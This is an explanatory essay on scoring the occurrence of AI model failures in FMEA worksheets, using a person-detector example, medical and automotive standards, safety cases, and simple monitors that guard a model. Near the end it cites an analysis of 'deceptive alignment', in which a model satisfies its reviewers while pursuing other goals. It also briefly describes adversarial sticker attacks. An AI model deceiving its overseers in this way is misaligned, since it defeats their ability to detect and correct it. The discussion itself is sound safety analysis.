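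An RPN can still be useful to a single team that compares similar rows on one scale and discusses the results. Even then, multiplying the three scores adds little to what the team could learn by looking at them separately.

### Counting a monitor twice

A team can credit the same safeguard twice, in both the occurrence and the detection columns. The person detector has a severity of 10 for a crushed worker, an occurrence of 4, and a detection score of 4 for a mat that misses 1% of cases, so its RPN is 160. If the team instead bases occurrence on only the misses that get past the mat, the rate is 0.0008%, which ranks 1. Keeping the detection score at 4 then lowers the RPN to 40, as if the machine had two independent mats.

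An analyst can easily count a safeguard twice by accident, because field records usually show only the failures that got past the safeguards. *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look‐up tables* describes this problem in radiotherapy, where a second person checks manual dose calculations. The check catches serious mistakes but does not show how often people make them. A hospital that based its occurrence rank on the mistakes that reached patients, and then gave the check a good detection score, would count the check twice.

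Kalavagunta and colleagues avoided the error. They tested the metal leaves that shape a radiotherapy beam on 11 machines over seven years, and based the occurrence score on the share of tests that failed. They then compared two weekly test programmes. For one failure mode, the more thorough programme lowered the detection score from 4 to 2, so the RPN fell from 192 to 96, below their limit of 125. Occurrence stayed at 8 because better tests do not stop the leaves from failing.

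The detection column on a car industry worksheet normally rates tests done before production, so a mat that works only while the machine is running does not belong there. Those tests can also be counted twice, because the corrections by AIAG and VDA (2020) allow a team to list validation tests as detection controls and use them to lower the occurrence rank. SAE International (2021) added to its standard a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, which has separate criteria for frequency and monitoring and is a better place for a safeguard such as the mat. Whatever form a team uses, it should state in the occurrence column whether the rate applies before or after the monitor.

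### Action priority and the criticality number

The action priority tables that replaced the RPN in the 2019 car industry handbook give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. A team that gets a "high" rating must propose an improvement or explain in writing why the present controls are good enough.

Ma and colleagues use a simpler matrix of severity and occurrence, which they attribute to the AIAG and VDA handbook. For severities from 6 to 10, they add the two ranks. A total of 9 to 11 is medium risk, and 12 or more is high. The person detector has 10 + 4 = 14, so its risk is high with or without the extra rank from the confidence limit. The medical row has 8 + 3 = 11, so its risk is medium, but one more rank of occurrence would make it high. An occurrence of 1 normally makes the risk low, but Ma and colleagues raise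 it to medium if the severity is 9 or 10. This change is wise because occurrence is so uncertain.

These tables avoid the worst effects of multiplication, because a deadly fault can no longer rank below a long list of minor ones. They still start from an occurrence rank, so they carry over any mistake in the unit, the scale or the treatment of the monitor.

The criticality number avoids ranks altogether. It comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard better known as MIL-STD-1629A. The military cancelled it in 1998, but engineers still use it. As PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality* sets out, the number for one failure mode is

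C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the item's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure leads to the effect in question, and t is the operating time, in hours or cycles.

The person detector raises about 0.09 false alarms an hour if there are 18 empty cases an hour, and misses 0.0016 people an hour. Its total failure rate λ is therefore 0.0916 an hour, and misses make up a share α of 0.0175. The mat lets through 1% of misses, so β is 0.01. Over a year of continuous operation,

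C = 0.01 × 0.0175 × 0.0916 × 8,760 ≈ 0.14

which means 0.14 dangerous misses a year, the same rate as the confusion matrix gave. At the upper confidence limit the number is 0.25.

| How the team counts the mat | Occurrence | Detection | RPN at severity 10 | Severity and occurrence matrix | Criticality number, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 10 | 400 | High | 14 |
| In detection only | 4 | 4 | 160 | High | 0.14 |
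| In occurrence only | 1 | 10 | 100 | Medium | 0.14 |
| In both | 1 | 4 | 40 | Medium | 0.0014 (wrong) |

The second and third rows describe the same machine and count the mat once, but their RPNs and matrix risk levels differ. Only the criticality number is the same in both. Using it does not prevent double counting, but it makes the error easier to notice. A value of 0.0014 means one dangerous miss in about 700 years, which anyone can compare with the machine's record.

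The criticality number also reflects how often people approach the machine. If they approached it twice a year instead of twice an hour, the detector's occurrence rank per approach would still be 4 and its RPN would still be 160, but its criticality number would fall from 0.14 to 0.000016.

ReliaSoft notes that the calculation assumes a constant failure rate and a small λ. The 14 in the table's first row can therefore only be an expected number of misses, not a probability.

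The criticality number also leaves out severity. DSI's *FMECA Criticality Report* warns that the numbers cannot be compared across severity classes, so they do not produce a single list of priorities. The detector's false alarms, for example, have a criticality number of about 790 a year, more than 5,000 times that of the dangerous misses, but they only stop the machine. To account for severity, the military standard has analysts plot failures on a grid with severity on one axis.

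Pan and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of the violations that occur. This requires a common unit of harm, so a factory would have to decide how many hours of lost production equal one injury. They also point out that most failures by AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average severity therefore depends mostly on the catastrophes, which a team may never have seen in testing.

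## What should go in the occurrence column when no rate can be defended?

A team that cannot defend a failure rate should enter the highest rank, 10, mark it "assumed", and set the row's priority from the severity of the failure and the protection outside the model. Without the label, readers would take the 10 for a measurement. An assumed 10 does not show that the machine is safe, so that claim needs other support. The table shows the options for the person detector's main failure mode, "person present but not detected".

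| Approach | Entry in the occurrence column | What supports the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the failure | 10 (assumed) | Whatever protects people when the model fails |
| Require rigour | No rank; the level of rigour required, and whether the team met it | The development process |
| Rely on a simple monitor | 10 (assumed), plus a separate row for the monitor | The monitor's own failure rate |
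| Argue a safety case | A reference to the relevant claim | The argument and its evidence |

### Failures without a stable rate

Some failures have no stable rate, however much a team tests. Attacks are the clearest case, because the attacker chooses the input. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It describes how an attacker can completely change a model's answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have also fooled models with stickers on real objects, and an attack that fools one model often fools others. A detector might work for years and then miss everyone who wears a certain sticker, so its failure rate would depend on who attacked it and how hard they tried.

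*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses phishing emails to show why the usual statistics fail when attackers adapt. If each email has an independent 1% chance of getting past a detection model, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63%. But real attackers learn from their failures, so the 101st email is more likely to work than the first, and the calculation understates the risk. Security teams have scoring schemes for threats, but Khlaaf points out that the scores are subjective.

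Situations that nobody has sampled are a problem even without an attacker. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, testing cannot give a hard upper bound on a model's error rate, only a confidence limit for a particular mix of inputs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also suggests including rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur in use. This helps find failures, but the share of failures in the test no longer estimates the failure rate in use. If a fifth of the people in a test crouch and the detector misses all of them, the miss rate in the test is at least 20%. In a warehouse where 1 person in 1,000 crouches, those misses would add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. Reweighting can correct for the difference, but only for situations the team thought to include.

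General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no fixed operational profile. Khlaaf argues that they have too many possible applications for anyone to assess their overall risk, and wants each intended use assessed separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and issue no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters could measure how often the summaries omit a drug, but the model's developer could not turn that figure into a failure rate for its other uses.

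### Assuming that the failure will happen

The best-known version of the assumption is in medical software. Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining such software, manufacturers set the probability of a software failure at 100% when deciding how strictly the standard applies, on the grounds that nobody can estimate it reliably.

Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer assumes that the software fails, but not that the failure injures someone. The manufacturer then considers protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a pump can run. If that keeps the risk acceptable, the software is in class A, the least strict. Otherwise it is in class B if the worst outcome is a minor injury, and class C if someone could die or be seriously injured. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made this classification more risk-based than it was in the current edition (2006).

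A second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Qualio, a software vendor, says the lower level would cover software that could do only negligible harm or is "very unlikely" to contribute to harm, and that external protection would still count. "Very unlikely" brings back a judgement of likelihood, although that judgement may rest on the external protection. IntuitionLabs, another vendor, reports that the revision was still a committee draft in mid-2026 and that publication could slip to 2029, so manufacturers will have to work with the present wording for some time.

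The car industry does something similar when it assigns its own integrity levels, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ISO 26262 table for assigning them. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where a malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm, but not how often the malfunction happens. For the most severe and least controllable harm, the level is D in a common situation and A in a very rare one.

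Applied to the person detector, the assumption means that all protection comes from the pressure mat. With two approaches an hour and a mat that misses 1% of people, the machine would fail to stop for someone

2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 times an hour

or once every 50 hours, compared with once in about seven years at the measured miss rate. To get below 0.00001 an hour, the mat could miss at most 1 person in 200,000. This is the main advantage of the approach, because the team learns how good the mat must be without testing the detector at all.

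A default rank of 10 does not reflect improvements to the model, so a new version that misses a tenth as many people still ranks 10. If every model failure in the worksheet has the same rank, the column also cannot help the team choose between them. The approach therefore suits a first analysis, or a machine with strong independent protection, but it is a poor guide to which of a model's weaknesses to fix.

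### Requiring rigour instead of a rate

For conventional software, the safety integrity level (SIL) sets a standard for development work instead of a failure rate, an approach Khlaaf calls "production excellence". Developers may have to use methods such as formal proofs or systematic analysis of the code. Their work can be checked before anyone uses the product, without waiting for failures.

Many of these methods do not transfer well to a trained model. ISO/IEC TR 5469 reviews the tables of methods in IEC 61508 row by row and finds that most of the coding rules can apply to the software libraries around the model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI application but hardly for the whole. The underlying reason, according to Khlaaf, is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team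 can therefore follow every step correctly and still produce a detector that misses people who crouch.

The "AI-SIL" proposal adapts the idea to learned systems. Engineers first separate the AI components from the conventional ones and assign a SIL to the function. They then judge how varied and unpredictable the model's inputs are, and how complex its outputs are, including whether the same input can produce different outputs. The SIL and these two judgements together determine the required level of rigour. A model that reads three pressure gauges and outputs "open" or "closed" would need less rigour than one that reads camera images, and a language model that writes free text would need even more.

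This is a sensible way to decide where to focus effort, because a team can judge complexity before it has test results. But complexity is not a failure rate, and a level of rigour is useful only if the methods it requires are effective. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Adler and Kläs consider adding AI methods to the SIL tables. They argue that the new methods for a given SIL would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software. They doubt that AI can meet the SIL failure limits in practice, since SIL 4 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

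*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for railways, where developers typically aim for accuracies of 80% to 99%. Accuracy is not a miss rate, but the difference doesn't matter much here, because a detector that missed 1% of people at two approaches an hour would fail 0.02 times an hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Extra care in development may improve such a model, but it is not safe to assume that it would close the gap.

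Developers of the most capable models have their own levels, which set safeguards according to what a model can do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares these levels with SILs and suggests that shared industry standards for them would help, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. A capability level helps developers decide how well to guard a model, but it doesn't indicate how often the model fails.

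### Giving the safety claim to a simple monitor

Engineers can analyse a simple, conventional monitor, such as the pressure mat, with existing methods. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that where testing alone cannot give enough confidence, engineers also have to understand thoroughly how a system works inside. They can do that for the mat and its relay, but not for a large neural network.

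The worksheet then needs two rows. The detector's row keeps its assumed rank of 10. The monitor's row covers a failure such as "mat does not stop the machine when someone steps on it", which engineers can rank using hardware failure data and proof tests. Where it works, this is the strongest of the four approaches, because the analysis can rely on a number engineers know how to estimate instead of one nobody can defend.

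This approach works only if the monitor can recognise the danger without the model's help. A mat can detect a person's weight, and a speed limiter can measure speed, but no simple device can recognise that the shape ahead of a driverless car is a child. A monitor may use AI, but the team must then show that it does not fail in the same situations as the model, which is as hard here as it was for the freight train's redundant classifiers.

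The monitor must also act in time. The example machine takes one second to stop, and a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the mat has to start at least that far from the moving parts. The machine will then stop for everyone who comes within 1.6 metres, and the camera can only make it react earlier. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the system ends up behaving like the limiter, and there is little point in having the model. It suggests calculating limits from the system's movement, so that the monitor steps in only when the system would otherwise soon be unable to reach a safe state. Such a monitor restricts the model less but is harder to design and check.

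A model can also make the monitor act more often. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends a rule-based protective layer in many cases, but warns that AI may increase the number of demands on a safety system. Extra demands add few hazardous events if the monitor fails only through hidden hardware faults, but many more if it misjudges a fixed share of situations, as a model does. The model's behaviour therefore still matters, so the team should count how often the monitor has to act.

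### Arguing through a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something the team can show. For the example machine, the main claim might be that it fails to stop for someone less than once in 100,000 hours. Three smaller claims would support it:

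- People approach no more than twice an hour.
- The detector misses fewer than 5 in 10,000 of them.
- The mat catches at least 99% of the people the detector misses.

A counter at the door could support the claim about approaches, but the test with 8 misses in 10,000 would not support the claim about the detector. Unlike an occurrence rank, the safety case would show readers exactly where the argument fails. It would also have to state its assumptions, for example that people at the site dress and move like those in the test.

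*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) discusses safety cases for industrial machinery, where the question is becoming urgent because the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A person detector that uses AI may then need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. If no detailed standard exists for the product, the manufacturer has to justify its safety another way.

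Wolny and colleagues see a consensus among safety researchers in favour of safety cases, but say the empirical evidence that they work is weak, partly because experiments would be expensive. They found no detailed example of a safety case for AI in machinery, and note that following the available guidance does not guarantee that a notified body will accept the result.

There is also no agreed structure. One popular method leads teams to claim that the training data are "sufficiently" good and the trained model "sufficiently" correct. But how good the data must be depends on how well the model performs, so the team cannot settle the claims separately. The word "sufficient" can also hide the lack of a number. If the claim about the detector were only that its miss rate was "sufficiently low", the 8 misses would not contradict it.

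Wolny and colleagues suggest using the safety case to control how quickly a manufacturer deploys a product. The manufacturer could begin with a few machines and a human supervisor, collect data on the doubtful assumptions, and install more as the safety case gets stronger. This is good advice for a learned system, provided someone records the misses and the manufacturer is willing to stop if the safety case gets weaker.

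### What the standards say

IEC 61508, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 do not set a general numerical target for a model's errors.

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against AI at SIL 2 and above in one row of a table of software techniques. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Read literally, it covers programs that use AI to correct faults, not detectors that look for people. Engineers have often read it as advice against AI in any part of a safety function, even diagnostics. IET describes current practice under the standard as not allowing AI components to implement safety functions directly. The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but it would not help a manufacturer much, because a trained model would still struggle to meet the standard's other software requirements. IEC is reviewing the row for future editions.

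ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance rather than requirements. It says that no suitable set of methods was known at the time of publication for class III, the hardest of the three classes of AI mentioned earlier. Where nobody can prove that a function is correct, it advises teams to derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system and to justify that rate. The person detector's limit of 5 misses in 10,000 came from this backward calculation.

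ISO and IEC are turning the report into requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page for Part 1, lists requirements on methods, processes and architectures, including conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its content could change.

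For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. It asks each project to make its own safety argument, and includes a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, on definitions and general requirements.

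ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system does not perform well enough. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers choose a principle for acceptable risk, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and then turn it into measurable targets for each type of driving situation. A car company that follows these standards may therefore end up with a numerical target that it set itself.

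### The case for giving a number anyway

Khlaaf disagrees with Touzet and colleagues about how much can be done now. In 2023, Khlaaf treated the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem and left how to determine it outside the proposed framework. Touzet and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation SaferAI, accept that data are scarce but want analysts to estimate likelihoods anyway.

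They argue that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and to weigh risks against benefits. With numbers, analysts can also see which step in a chain of events contributes most to the harm, and which missing data would be most worth collecting. An estimate can also include a range to show its uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace this work, because it does not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely each one is.

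When there is no failure record, one recommendation is to ask several experts, using training and a formal procedure to reduce bias. Analysts can then use the answers as a Bayesian prior. Suppose a detector always misses people who crouch, and three experts estimate that 0.1%, 0.5% and 5% of the people who approach will crouch. On the Task Group 100 scale, these estimates rank 4, 6 and 9.

The team couldn't defend any single rank, but the spread is useful because it shows that they should find out how many people crouch. Watching the machine for a week would cover about 336 approaches. If nobody crouched, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.9%, which corresponds to rank 7 and makes the 5% estimate implausible. If the team had just assumed a rank of 10, they would not have seen that a week of watching was worthwhile.

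This is the best argument against leaving the column blank, and it works well when the team can count the uncertain quantity. It is much weaker for attackers and for behaviour nobody has yet observed. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

Their own sample analysis shows the difficulty. It covers "deceptive alignment", a failure mode in which a model learns to satisfy its human reviewers while pursuing other goals. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero", and the chance of detecting it as extremely low, and conclude that its criticality is extreme. If severity and detection both rank 10 and "low" means a rank from 1 to 3, the risk priority number is between 100 and 300 out of 1,000, so the urgency comes almost entirely from the severity and the lack of detection. "Not estimated" would be a more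 accurate occurrence entry, and the failure would deserve just as much attention.
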